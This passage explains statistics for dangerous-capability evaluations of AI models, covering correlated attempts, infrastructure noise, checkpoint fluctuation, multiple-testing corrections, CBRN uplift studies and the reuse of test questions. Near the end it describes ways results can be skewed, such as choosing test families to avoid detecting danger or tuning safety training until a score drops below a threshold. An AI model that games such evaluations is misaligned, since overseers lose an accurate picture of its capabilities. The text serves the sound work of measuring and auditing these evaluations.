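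A common mistake is to count every attempt at a task as independent evidence. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, has 89 tasks with at least five attempts at each. A LessWrong post, *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, found that repeated attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8. Treating them as independent made the confidence intervals half as wide as they should have been. After accounting for the correlation, 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

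Tasks can also resemble one another. If a developer takes c tasks from each source, such as a single software project or a single template, and λ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (c − 1)λ.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions on real results. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole test. Variants of one mathematics template were far more alike, with λ around 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates. A test with 100 questions about only a few pathogens might have the same weakness, and 4 points would then greatly underestimate its error.

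Extra attempts are most useful when the developer wants to know how reliably a model behaves on particular prompts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly sent models the same safety prompts and found that models with similar scores on a shallow test could fail at substantially different rates when the prompts were repeated. Broadwater treats the attempts as independent but warns that shared conditions, such as a temporary service fault, could make the estimates seem more precise than they are.

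### Graders, prompts and computers

The variance formula assumes that the test stays the same, but changes to the prompt wording, the grader or the hardware can all affect a score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance of a single result into nine parts, including differences between tasks, differences between equivalent prompts, and interactions between the two. In an interaction, a rewording helps on some tasks and hurts on others, which a developer can't see by testing only one wording.

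*AgentLens* concluded that scores varied between runs mainly because the agent completed the task in some runs but not others, rather than because the AI judge scored inconsistently. Formal checks of task completion accounted for 60.5% of the variance in its overall index. This result comes from one model and one judge, and a test that relies on judging long written answers could behave differently.

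Infrastructure can affect scores more. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of the recommended resources. This was partly because fewer tasks crashed, as infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. But above about three times the recommended resources, success rose faster than errors fell, because the model could use approaches that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, the effect was only 1.54 percentage points.

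A 6-point shift is larger than the standard error in the running example, and adding tasks doesn't reduce it. If a developer tests every checkpoint under the same tight limit, all the scores will understate what a user with better equipment could get from the model. Changing the limit halfway through training could look like a jump in ability. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed allocation and a separate, higher cut-off, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two settings don't differ meaningfully. Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows this approach and has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

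Sometimes part of a test won't run. OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure issues, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. The type of graphics processor can also shift the result for identical weights, as *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) found when measuring how well small models predict text. Models tested in the same session shift together, so they can still be compared fairly with each other, but the shift still affects any comparison with a fixed threshold.

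### Fluctuation from one training step to the next

Even a perfectly stable test would give successive checkpoints different scores, because training keeps changing the model. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this fluctuation on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code. It evaluated 465 models, including 225 small ones trained on 25 different text collections, 73 openly available models, and 25 used to fit scaling laws, which predict a large model's performance from smaller models. It also tested the last 30 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

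Noise here means the standard deviation of the scores of a model's final checkpoints, divided by their average. Signal is the largest score difference between any two models trained with similar amounts of computation, also divided by the average score. The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise. At an average score of 80%, a noise value of 0.03 means a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points between checkpoints.

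Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters each to test whether noise across a run's final checkpoints reflects other kinds of variation. Ten differed only in their random starting values and ten only in the order of their training data. Benchmarks that were noisy across the final checkpoints were also noisy in these comparisons. The R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, was 0.82 for starting values, 0.86 for data order and 0.95 for fluctuation over the whole training run. A developer can therefore learn which benchmarks are unstable from a single run. Five checkpoints give a rough estimate of the noise. With 20, the estimate was reliably within 20% for 34 of 39 benchmarks and averages.

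The ratio also predicted whether a benchmark was useful for choosing training data. Across benchmarks, it accounted for 63% of the variation in how often small models ranked two text collections in the same order as larger models did. Noise alone accounted for 43% of the variation in the error of scaling-law predictions.

The team tried three remedies:

- **Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark.** The 16 subjects with the highest ratios in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, ranked text collections correctly 2.6 points more often than the full test. For AutoBencher, a set of machine-written questions, six subjects gave a gain of 5 points.
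- **Averaging the final checkpoints.** On the 30-benchmark average, correct rankings rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Scaling-law predictions improved on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.
- **Scoring the probability of the correct answer.** This replaces pass or fail with a measure closely related to the loss in Pachocki's proposal. It raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on a set of school mathematics problems and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a set of programming problems. Correct rankings became more frequent on 90% of benchmarks.

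The third remedy had the largest effect on tasks that small models almost never pass, where pass-or-fail scores contain little information. But it requires a known correct answer, and many agent tasks have no single correct sequence of actions.

For some benchmarks, adding questions beyond about 1,000 brought smaller reductions in noise, and 300 questions from one science test gave less noise than 30,000 from AutoBencher. This is consistent with the variance formula, since scores fluctuate partly because the model itself changes, and a longer test measures those changes more precisely but doesn't remove them.

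These noise figures exclude the error that comes from which questions were chosen, since every checkpoint answers the same ones. Wang makes this criticism of training curves in general. A curve can be smooth and still be several points too high throughout.

Step-to-step fluctuation, such as a brief rise, counts as error if the developer wants to know what level training has reached. But if the developer wants to know what one saved copy can do, a brief rise to a true pass rate of 81% is a real crossing of the threshold.

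### How Olmo 3's developers chose their benchmarks

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later generation of the same openly documented models, describes how the developers applied the method. They measured noise on the final 50 checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and signal on ten outside models trained with a similar amount of computation. They then replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where these existed. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching which answer they favoured.

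The developers repeated the analysis for midtraining, a later stage that uses more specialised data, with checkpoints from five preliminary runs. CruxEval, which tests how well models predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, was noisy enough to dominate the coding average, so they removed it. They still treated it as useful because it measured a distinct and relevant ability.

They also used 23,000 scores from 70 outside models to group benchmarks that ranked models similarly. After some manual changes, there were six groups, including mathematics, code, and multiple-choice science questions. Averaging within a group reduces the effect of noise in any one benchmark without mixing unrelated abilities.

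A developer testing for dangerous capabilities should be slower to drop a noisy test than Olmo's developers were. They were choosing between training recipes, so a benchmark that couldn't separate the recipes was of little use to them. But a noisy test of planning a cyberattack may be the only one that measures that danger. It is better to report such a test separately, as CruxEval was, which keeps its results without letting its noise obscure the other scores.

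### What checkpoints share when they take the same test

If all 20 checkpoints in the running example attempt the same 100 tasks, an easy draw raises every score and a hard draw lowers every score. Suppose that the checkpoints are equally capable, find the same tasks difficult, and differ only in the randomness of their answers. The correlation between two of their scores is then

ρ = B/(B + W/K).

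With one attempt per task, ρ is 0.8 if differences between tasks account for 80% of the variance. With five attempts per task, it rises to about 0.95, because the extra attempts reduce only the part of the error that the checkpoints don't share.

A correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring checkpoints is plausible but probably towards the high end. Repeated runs of identical agents had correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 on Terminal-Bench, and neighbouring checkpoints should usually be slightly less correlated than repeated runs of the same checkpoint. Wang found that on many tests the variance of the difference between two models is about equal to the variance of one model's result, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 if the two models have equal variances.

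The table shows the effect on the running example. The figures for a correlation of 0.8 assume that the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Outcome | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false crossing, 20 checkpoints at 70% | 28% | 8% | 1.65% |
| At least one false crossing, 20 checkpoints at 75% | 96% | 41% | 15% |
| Three versions at exactly 80% all score below 80 | 9% | 29% | 44% |
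| Standard error of the average of five checkpoints at 80% | 1.8 points | 3.7 points | 4.0 points |

The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would give the same family-wise error rate. If F is that rate and a is the chance of a false crossing in one test, it equals

ln(1 − F)/ln(1 − a).

For 20 checkpoints with a true pass rate of 70% and a correlation of 0.8, this gives about 5. The number depends on the true pass rate, and at 75% the same correlation gives about 3. Some corrections for multiple tests use this correlation to preserve power.

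When checkpoint errors are correlated, fewer training runs have false crossings, but those that do have more of them. The expected number is 0.33 per run of 20 checkpoints at 70%, whatever the correlation. A run with any false crossings has 1.2 of them on average when the errors are independent, and about four when the correlation is 0.8. A developer who sees one checkpoint cross and checks its neighbours for confirmation may therefore find several more crossings, all produced by the same easy set of tasks. Reusing those tasks to test the next training run would inflate its scores too, even without any bias from tuning the model to them.

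Counting a crossing when any of three versions reaches the threshold makes a missed crossing less likely, but correlation also weakens this protection. A hard draw of tasks can bring all three scores below the threshold together, which raises the chance of a miss from 9% to 29% at a correlation of 0.8.

Testing two models on the same tasks makes them easier to compare, because the effect of which tasks were chosen largely cancels in the difference between their scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models tested on separate draws of questions must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Testing both on the same questions and averaging many attempts reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. This cancellation doesn't occur when a score is compared with a fixed threshold of 80%, because the threshold doesn't vary with the choice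 of tasks. A developer could gain some of the advantage by defining the threshold as a reference model's performance on the same tasks, provided that model's ability is a suitable level for the threshold.

### Averaging adjacent checkpoints

A score from one checkpoint can be misleading about a training run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models with and without an extra early stage of training. For one model, the extra stage appeared to raise the score on a grammar test by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint, but to lower it by 0.28 points when scores were averaged over six checkpoints. On broader averages of downstream tasks, the last checkpoint and the six-checkpoint average always ranked the models the same way, and they differed by only 0.54 points on average.

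Averaging scores over checkpoints works well for comparing two training runs on the same questions. When Wang compared two runs this way on SWE-bench Verified, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints increased the difference between them from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

The gain is much smaller for a threshold. The variance of an average of k equally capable checkpoints is the variance of one score multiplied by

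ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

At a correlation of 0.8, averaging the scores of five checkpoints reduces the standard error from 4.0 to 3.7 points, the same reduction as running one checkpoint five times on each task. To reduce the error that the checkpoints share, the developer has to draw new tasks, either by enlarging the test or by giving different checkpoints different tasks.

Averaging only the latest checkpoints, rather than the whole run, shortens the lag behind an improving model but doesn't remove it. If the true pass rate rises by s points per checkpoint, the average of the latest k checkpoints is too low for the newest one by

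s(k − 1)/2

points. With a rise of 1 point per checkpoint and an average of five, the lag is 2 points, so a checkpoint that has just reached 80% appears on average to be at 78%. Combining this lag with the random error gives a typical error of 4.2 points at a correlation of 0.8, slightly worse than using the newest score alone. If the errors were independent, the typical error would be 2.7 points, and averaging would still be worthwhile. At 3 points per checkpoint the lag reaches 6 points, which makes averaging a bad choice in either case.

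*MaP* (2025) averages the weights of several checkpoints and tests the merged model. This is meant to reduce fluctuation in the model itself, which *MaP* distinguishes from measurement noise. But the merged model has its own true pass rate, so a low score for it can't rule out that one of the original checkpoints, which the developer still has, has crossed the threshold.

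## Controlling the error rate over a whole family of checkpoints

A developer can limit false crossings over a whole training run by fixing the total risk in advance and making the tests strict enough that together they stay within it. The tests whose errors the developer counts together form a family, and the total risk it allows them is the family's error budget. With a budget of 5%, a run in which no checkpoint has crossed the threshold should have at most a 1 in 20 chance of producing any false crossings, however many checkpoints the developer tests.

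### Two ways to count errors

Let R be the number of null hypotheses that a researcher rejects and V the number of those rejections that are false. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, write the family-wise error rate as

P(V ≥ 1).

The false discovery rate is instead the average value of

V / max(R, 1),

the share of rejections that are false, which counts as zero when there are no rejections. If every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is false and the two rates are equal. They separate once there are real effects to find. A researcher who rejects 100 null hypotheses, five of them wrongly, has made a family-wise error, although 95% of the findings are correct.

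*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) tested 25 combinations of human and AI personality traits for each outcome it measured. It controlled the false discovery rate because it aimed to map a pattern of effects, and a stricter correction would have missed more of them. The family-wise error rate is a better fit for a developer watching a threshold, because a single false crossing may trigger stronger security or delay a release. The false discovery rate is more useful earlier, for example when choosing which of several hundred test results deserve a closer look.

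### Dividing the budget among 20 checkpoints

Suppose the developer in the running example considers a true pass rate of 70% clearly safe, and wants checkpoints at that level to trigger a false crossing in at most 5% of training runs. If the developer declares a crossing at 80 passes, each such checkpoint has a 1.65% chance of a false crossing, and a training run with 20 of them has up to a 33% chance of at least one.

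The Bonferroni correction divides the budget a equally among m tests, so each test uses the significance level a/m, here 0.05/20 = 0.25%. A checkpoint at 70% scores 82 or more 0.45% of the time, which is too often, and 83 or more 0.22% of the time, so the bar moves from 80 passes to 83. However the tests depend on each other, the family-wise error rate is at most m times the error rate of each test, here 20 × 0.22%, or about 4.3%.

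The stricter bar also misses more real crossings:

| True pass rate of one checkpoint | Scores 80 or more | Scores 83 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.65% | 0.22% |
| 80% | 56% | 27% |
| 85% | 93% | 76% |

A longer test can recover the lost power. At the corrected level, about 180 tasks per checkpoint would restore the 56% chance of detecting a true pass rate of 80%, and about 145 would restore the 93% chance at 85%.

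The 5% guarantee covers only checkpoints with a true pass rate of 70% or below. If a run levels off at 75%, 20 checkpoints with independent errors have a 54% chance of producing at least one score of 83 or more. To extend the guarantee to every checkpoint below the threshold, the developer has to compute the p-values at 80%, as in the single-version test. The Bonferroni correction then raises the number of passes required from 87 to 91, and the power at a true pass rate of 90% falls from 88% to 45%.

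The Šidák correction replaces the sum of the error probabilities with the exact formula for independent tests. Setting 1 − (1 − b)ᵐ equal to the budget a and solving for the level b of each test gives

b = 1 − (1 − a)^(1/m).

For 20 tests this is 0.256% instead of 0.25%, and the bar stays at 83. The correction assumes independent errors, which checkpoints tested on the same tasks don't have, and it gains almost nothing here.

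### Holm's method and closed testing

Holm's method improves on Bonferroni without assuming independence. The developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with a/m. If it passes, the developer compares the next smallest with a/(m − 1), then the next with a/(m − 2), and so on until one fails. The checkpoint with that p-value and all those with larger p-values are treated as below the capability threshold.

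For example, three checkpoints that score 84, 82 and 79 have p-values of 0.001, 0.0045 and 0.029 against a true pass rate of 70%. Bonferroni compares each p-value with 0.05/3 = 0.017 and rejects the first two null hypotheses. Holm compares them with 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05 respectively, and rejects all three.

The relaxation still keeps the chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis at or below a. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When Holm's method first rejects one of them, none of the m₀ has been rejected before, so the level is at most a/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ has a p-value that small is at most m₀ × a/m₀ = a.

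With 20 checkpoints, the bar under Holm's procedure stays at 83 passes until the developer has rejected nine null hypotheses, then drops to 82. It drops to 81 after 15 rejections and to 80 after 17. The highest score still has to meet the Bonferroni bar, so Holm's procedure doesn't make it easier to show that any checkpoint has crossed, which is usually the most important question. It does help a developer establish how many of the saved copies need protection. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the standard method for controlling the false discovery rate, relaxes the bar much faster. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × a/m, and rejects the null hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. Once ten checkpoints have clearly crossed, an eleventh needs only 80 passes, the same as with no correction.

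Holm's method is a special case of closed testing, which *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) applies to updates of medical software. For every group of checkpoints, the developer tests the hypothesis that all of them are below the threshold, using the full 5% level each time. It declares that a checkpoint has crossed only if it rejects the hypothesis for every group containing that checkpoint. To declare a crossing for the checkpoint that scored 79, it must reject the hypothesis for that checkpoint alone, for its pairing with each of the other two, and for all three together. Any false crossing would require rejecting the hypothesis for the group of exactly those checkpoints that really are below the threshold. Because that hypothesis is true, this happens at most 5% of the time.

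Twenty checkpoints form more than a million possible groups. Shortcuts such as Holm's make it unnecessary to test every group, provided that rejecting a group always identifies at least one member to reject.

Closed testing lets the developer choose the test for each group, and a test that accounts for correlation can be more powerful than Bonferroni. Feng and colleagues expect successive versions of an algorithm to be highly correlated, since they share training data and methods. Resampling can estimate how much this correlation matters. The developer arranges the results in a table with one row per task and one column per checkpoint, then draws 100 rows at random, allowing repeats. Keeping each row intact preserves the correlation, because a task that was easy for one checkpoint stays easy for its neighbours. The developer then subtracts each checkpoint's original score from its score on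 the new draw and records the largest of the 20 differences. After several thousand draws, the bar should be set above 70% by the margin that only 5% of these largest differences exceed.

At a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of tests is only about five, so the bar drops from 83 to about 81. Power rises to 46% at a true pass rate of 80% and to 89% at 85%, without any additional tasks. The gain disappears if the correlation is lower than the developer estimated.

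### When the number of checkpoints is unknown

All these methods need m in advance, and Holm's also needs every p-value because it sorts them. A developer often doesn't know how long a run will last and has to act on each result as it arrives. Tian and Ramdas study this problem, which they call online testing. Online testing differs from sequential testing, in which a researcher tests a single hypothesis repeatedly as more data come in.

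Their starting point is a method called alpha-spending. The developer chooses non-negative shares γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on that add up to 1, and tests checkpoint t at the level a × γₜ. The levels add up to a, so the Bonferroni argument still works for any number of checkpoints and any dependence between them. One convenient choice is the level

a/(t(t + 1)).

Since 1/(t(t + 1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when the shares are added, and the total approaches 1 without exceeding it. With a 5% budget and a null hypothesis of 70%, the developer gets these bars:

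| Checkpoint | Significance level | Passes needed | Power at a true pass rate of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 80 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 82 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 84 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 85 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.012% | 87 | 35% |

A finite error budget spread over an endless sequence of tests must leave less and less for later tests. This is a poor fit for capability testing, because models usually improve during training. The series gives half the budget to the first checkpoint, which is the least likely to have crossed the threshold, and the later tests, where a real crossing is most likely, have the least power.

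Tian and Ramdas show that slower spending gives more power over a long enough sequence, but can waste the budget if testing stops early. They used shares proportional to 1/t^1.1 in an analysis of genetic experiments on mice. In the running example, these shares would raise the first checkpoint's bar from 80 to 82 but lower the twentieth's only from 87 to 86. About 70% of the budget would remain unspent after 20 checkpoints.

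A developer that can name a generous maximum number of checkpoints does better by splitting its error budget equally. Dividing 5% among 50 possible checkpoints sets the bar at 84 passes for each, only one more than for 20 checkpoints. Doubling the maximum to 100 raises the bar to 85, so overestimating the number of checkpoints makes little difference. Tian and Ramdas also derive the best shares when the strength and likelihood of real effects vary over the sequence. A developer with a reliable forecast could therefore reserve more of its budget for the weeks when it expects the model to approach the threshold, as long as it fixes the shares before seeing the results.

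Some methods recover part of the budget. The online fallback procedure passes a test's level on to later tests when that test rejects its null hypothesis. The procedure is valid under any dependence between the tests, but Tian and Ramdas found a noticeable gain only when real effects cluster at the start. In a training run they cluster at the end, and the developer has already found its first crossing by the time there is any level to pass on.

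Their preferred method, ADDIS-spending, suits a rising capability better. With its default settings, a test uses up a place in the series only if its p-value is above 1/4 and no higher than 1/2. Higher p-values are exempt because they could not have been false crossings, and lower ones because they may come from a real effect. In exchange, each test runs at a quarter of its usual level. Suppose the first 19 checkpoints in the running example all score 70 or less, which gives them p-values above 1/2. The twentieth still has the first share, so its level is 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.625%, and it needs 82 passes instead of 87.

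ADDIS-spending, however, requires p-values that are independent or that depend only on recent p-values. The p-values from twenty checkpoints that attempt the same 100 tasks meet neither condition. A developer that tested every checkpoint on a new set of tasks could use ADDIS-spending.

### Who has to prove what

So far the null hypothesis has been that a checkpoint is below the threshold, and every correction has made it harder to declare a crossing. If the developer must instead show that its models are safe, the null hypothesis becomes that a checkpoint is at or above the threshold, and a single checkpoint has to score 72 or less to reject it. How to treat 20 checkpoints then depends on what the developer wants to claim about them.

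To support a claim that every checkpoint is below the threshold, a developer can test each one at the full level a and make the claim only if every checkpoint passes. Statisticians call this the intersection–union principle. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger 1980, the report version of a paper published in 1982) applies the same rule to upholstery fabric that must meet nine standards, including strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. If the fabric fails any standard, the buyer can accept it only when the test of that property errs, which happens with probability at most a. The other eight tests can only make a wrong acceptance less likely.

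The same reasoning applies to the 20 checkpoints. If one of them is at 80%, the developer can wrongly declare them all safe only if that one scores 72 or less, which has a probability of 3.4%. The individual tests therefore need no correction. Berger later cleared up a confusion with the similarly named union–intersection method, in which any single rejection is enough. That method does need stricter individual tests (Berger and Senn, 2014, *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*).

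Safe families often fail when every test must pass. If 20 checkpoints each have a true pass rate of 60% and their errors are independent, the chance that they all score 72 or less is 91%. That chance falls to 32% at a true pass rate of 65% and to under 0.1% at 70%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the chance at 70% rises to about 38%.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a paper on experiments that compare product versions, proves that a rule of this kind requires adjusting the power of the tests instead of their significance level. To clear a safe family at least 80% of the time, however the test results depend on one another, each of the 20 tests can have at most a 1% chance of wrongly holding back a safe checkpoint. For checkpoints at 70%, that requires about 300 tasks per checkpoint.

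An easier way to gain power would be to raise the significance level. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that researchers may do this to offset the low power of these tests. The argument for it is that the rule is often stricter than its nominal level suggests. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) points out that if two independent tests each have error rate a and both null hypotheses are true, the chance of wrongly rejecting both is only a². But Berger proves that, under mild conditions, the error rate can reach the full a when one property just fails its standard and all the others are very good. A training run whose last checkpoint has just reached the threshold, after earlier ones well below it, looks much like that, so raising the level would weaken the protection there.

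Now suppose the developer wants to release just one version, and chooses it because it passed. A candidate at exactly 80% has a 3.4% chance of scoring 72 or less. If the candidates' errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with three candidates and 50% with 20. Feng and colleagues set up their problem this way. Their null hypothesis is that an update is unacceptable, and the family-wise error rate is the chance of approving at least one unacceptable update. The Bonferroni correction lowers the maximum passing score from 72 to 70 for three candidates and to 67 for 20.

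This table collects the rules for 20 versions, a threshold of 80% and a 5% budget:

| Claim | Level of each test | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| At least one version has crossed | 0.25% | Any version scores 91 or more |
| Every version is below the threshold | 5% | All 20 score 72 or less |
| A version named before testing is below | 5% | That version scores 72 or less |
| A version chosen because it passed is below | 0.25% | That version scores 67 or less |

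A developer might switch between these claims without noticing. If it sets out to clear all 20 versions, finds that two scored 74, and releases one of the other 18, it has moved from the claim in the second row to the one in the fourth.

### Should corrections be lenient?

Correcting for multiple tests can make evidence of danger statistically non-significant, as a dispute over an early OpenAI study shows. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gave 50 biology experts and 50 students research tasks on five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher. OpenAI tested the metrics, tasks and groups separately, and none of the differences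 was significant after a Bonferroni correction. A footnote disclosed that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only that metric.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the Bonferroni correction was a mistake here, because it is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons, and this study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. Marcus added that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by luck only one time in 32. That figure assumes the tasks are independent, but the same experts attempted all of them, so an unusually able group could have come out ahead on every task. Marcus's first argument is stronger. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the results would have been significant without the correction, and concluded that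 neither this study nor a similar one from the RAND Corporation was definitive. OpenAI warned that standard methods aim to minimize false positives, while false negatives may be much more harmful in this setting.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends lenient corrections for studies of harmful uplift because of the same concern. It also recommends that researchers who find no significant effect run an equivalence test before claiming safety. The null hypothesis of this test is that a worrying effect exists, so researchers must show evidence that the true effect lies within limits set in advance.

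Amazon took a stricter approach in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study of an unreleased model. The researchers recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some wrote plans from scratch with the model's help, while others used it to revise plans they had already written. The core criterion for material uplift required at least one measure of plan quality to improve in both comparisons. Each improvement had to be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and amount to at least 10% of the measure's range.

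Only the radiological plans met this criterion. The chemical plans showed some uplift in revision, but only in the non-scientific side of the operation. Requiring both comparisons to succeed already reduces false alarms, and applying Bonferroni as well makes the rule stricter. Requiring a minimum effect is easier to defend, because a very large study could otherwise find a statistically significant but trivial improvement.

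Amazon then added training and content filters aimed at the radiological risk, and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. That result is reassuring only to the extent that the second test had the power to detect remaining uplift. A correction to prevent false alarms reduces that power, which makes any mitigation more likely to appear successful.

False alarms also do harm. Unnecessary safeguards can block legitimate research, follow-up studies take up scarce experts' time, and staff who have seen several false alarms may hesitate over a real one. As a rough calculation, suppose that one training run in ten ends with a single checkpoint at 85%, after others far below the threshold, and that each of the other runs has 20 checkpoints at 70% with independent errors. Lowering the bar from 83 to 80 would catch 1.7 more crossings per 100 runs and cause false alarms in about 22 more.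 The lower bar is worthwhile if a missed crossing is at least 13 times as harmful as a false alarm, which seems likely for help with a biological weapon but may not be true for a threshold that merely triggers an internal review of a minor risk.

A developer that wants a more lenient test can still correct for repeated testing by openly choosing a larger error budget. Allowing 20% for the family instead of 5% lowers the bar to 81. The developer can also treat the first crossing as a signal to test again, in line with the distinction Gupta and colleagues draw between screening signals and confirmed findings. If a checkpoint must score 80 on the original test and 80 again on 100 new tasks, the family-wise error rate at a true success rate of 70% falls to about 0.5%, while the power at a true rate of 85% is 87%. Both figures are better than those for a single test with a bar of 83, and the developer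 needs the additional tasks only for checkpoints that cross the first time. This works only if the new tasks are an independent sample and the developer can take precautions while it waits for the second result.

### What belongs in the family

Whether a family covers one training run, one type of threat or a whole year changes the bar considerably. For the running example, with a null hypothesis of 70%:

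| Family | Number of tests | Passes needed | Power at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, one threat | 20 | 83 | 76% |
| Four runs in a year, one threat | 80 | 85 | 57% |
| Four runs in a year, three threats | 240 | 86 | 46% |

*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the conclusion a researcher draws. A claim about one hypothesis, based on one test, keeps its own error rate no matter how many other tests the researcher runs. A correction is necessary when any one of several results can establish a joint claim. By this reasoning, a statement that checkpoint 14 has crossed the threshold needs no correction if it stands alone, but a policy of strengthening security for the whole run as soon as any checkpoint crosses does need one.

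*Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026), a paper on clinical research, similarly groups tests by the question they answer. Tests of biological and cyber capabilities answer different questions and usually lead to different safeguards, so there is good reason to keep them in separate families. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that each weapons domain needs its own evaluation, because the model's effects varied so much between domains.

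If a developer chooses safeguards separately for each threat in each run, it is sensible to treat each of those combinations as a family. Errors still add up over time, so with four runs a year, three threats and a 5% error limit for each combination, the developer should expect up to 0.6 false crossings a year. It can publish that figure instead of merging all 240 tests into one family, which would greatly reduce its power to detect a real crossing.

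The choice of family also lets a developer influence the result. When the tests are meant to detect danger, a larger family means each test needs stronger evidence to show a crossing. A developer that would rather not find one therefore has a reason to add tests of early checkpoints that were never close to the threshold. When the developer has to prove that a selected version is safe, a smaller family makes this easier, so the developer has a reason to leave out candidates that failed. An outside reviewer can check for both practices only if the developer lists the family before testing begins.

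*Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether AI agents refuse harmful actions as well as harmful requests, defined its family in advance. It compared three sets of instructions on six models and divided a 5% error rate among the 18 planned comparisons, so each was tested at about 0.28%. Treating each model as its own family would have given a level of 1.7%. Sixteen of the comparisons were significant at the stricter level. But the analysis had pooled repeated runs of the same scenarios, which made the standard errors and p-values too small, and dividing the error rate doesn't correct for that. When the study kept only one randomly chosen run per configuration, 13 of the 16 were still consistently significant.

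## Using the same test questions again and again

Every correction so far assumes that the developer would have tested the same versions regardless of the earlier scores. This is true for checkpoints from a training run whose data, settings and length the developer fixed in advance, but not when someone changes the model or the prompt in response to the scores and tests the result on the same questions.

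The Bonferroni correction works regardless of how the errors of different tests depend on one another, but it requires each test to have its stated error rate, which reusing questions can change. A version with a true pass rate of 70% has a 0.22% chance of scoring 83 or more on 100 tasks that had no influence on it. That figure no longer applies if the developer used results on those tasks to build the version. In the extreme case, a weak model trained on the answers scores 100.

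The problem can arise even when a developer sees only the total score. Suppose a developer starts with a model at 70% and tries 19 small changes in turn. Each change turns failures into passes on 2% of all tasks of this kind and passes into failures on another 2%, so the true pass rate stays at 70%. The developer keeps a change whenever the score rises. By a normal approximation, the last version scores about 80 on average and reaches the Bonferroni bar of 83 in roughly a quarter of such runs, although the bar was meant to keep false crossings below 5%. If the developer instead tried each of the 19 changes separately on the original model, the best score would average only about 74. Both procedures use 20 tests, but the first accumulates changes that happened to suit these 100 tasks.

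*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates this adaptive dependence from the errors caused by choosing the best of several candidates and by testing many times. Ordinary corrections handle those two errors. Adaptive dependence arises only when a developer reuses questions.

### How test results get into a model

Information about the test can reach a model through training data, checkpoint selection and analysts' repeated decisions, according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The paper warns that even an overall score leaks information if it repeatedly influences which version to keep or when to stop. The practice is common. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), the developers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported its accuracy on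 the same data.

Reusing the same questions can make a model's dangerous capabilities look greater or smaller than they are. Anthropic's testers, for example, refined their prompts for Claude Mythos Preview by studying its failures. If testers do this on the questions they later score, the score will partly reflect prompts fitted to those questions. If a developer instead adjusts its safety training until the score falls below a threshold, the score may be too low, because the model may have lost the ability to answer these questions but not others like them.

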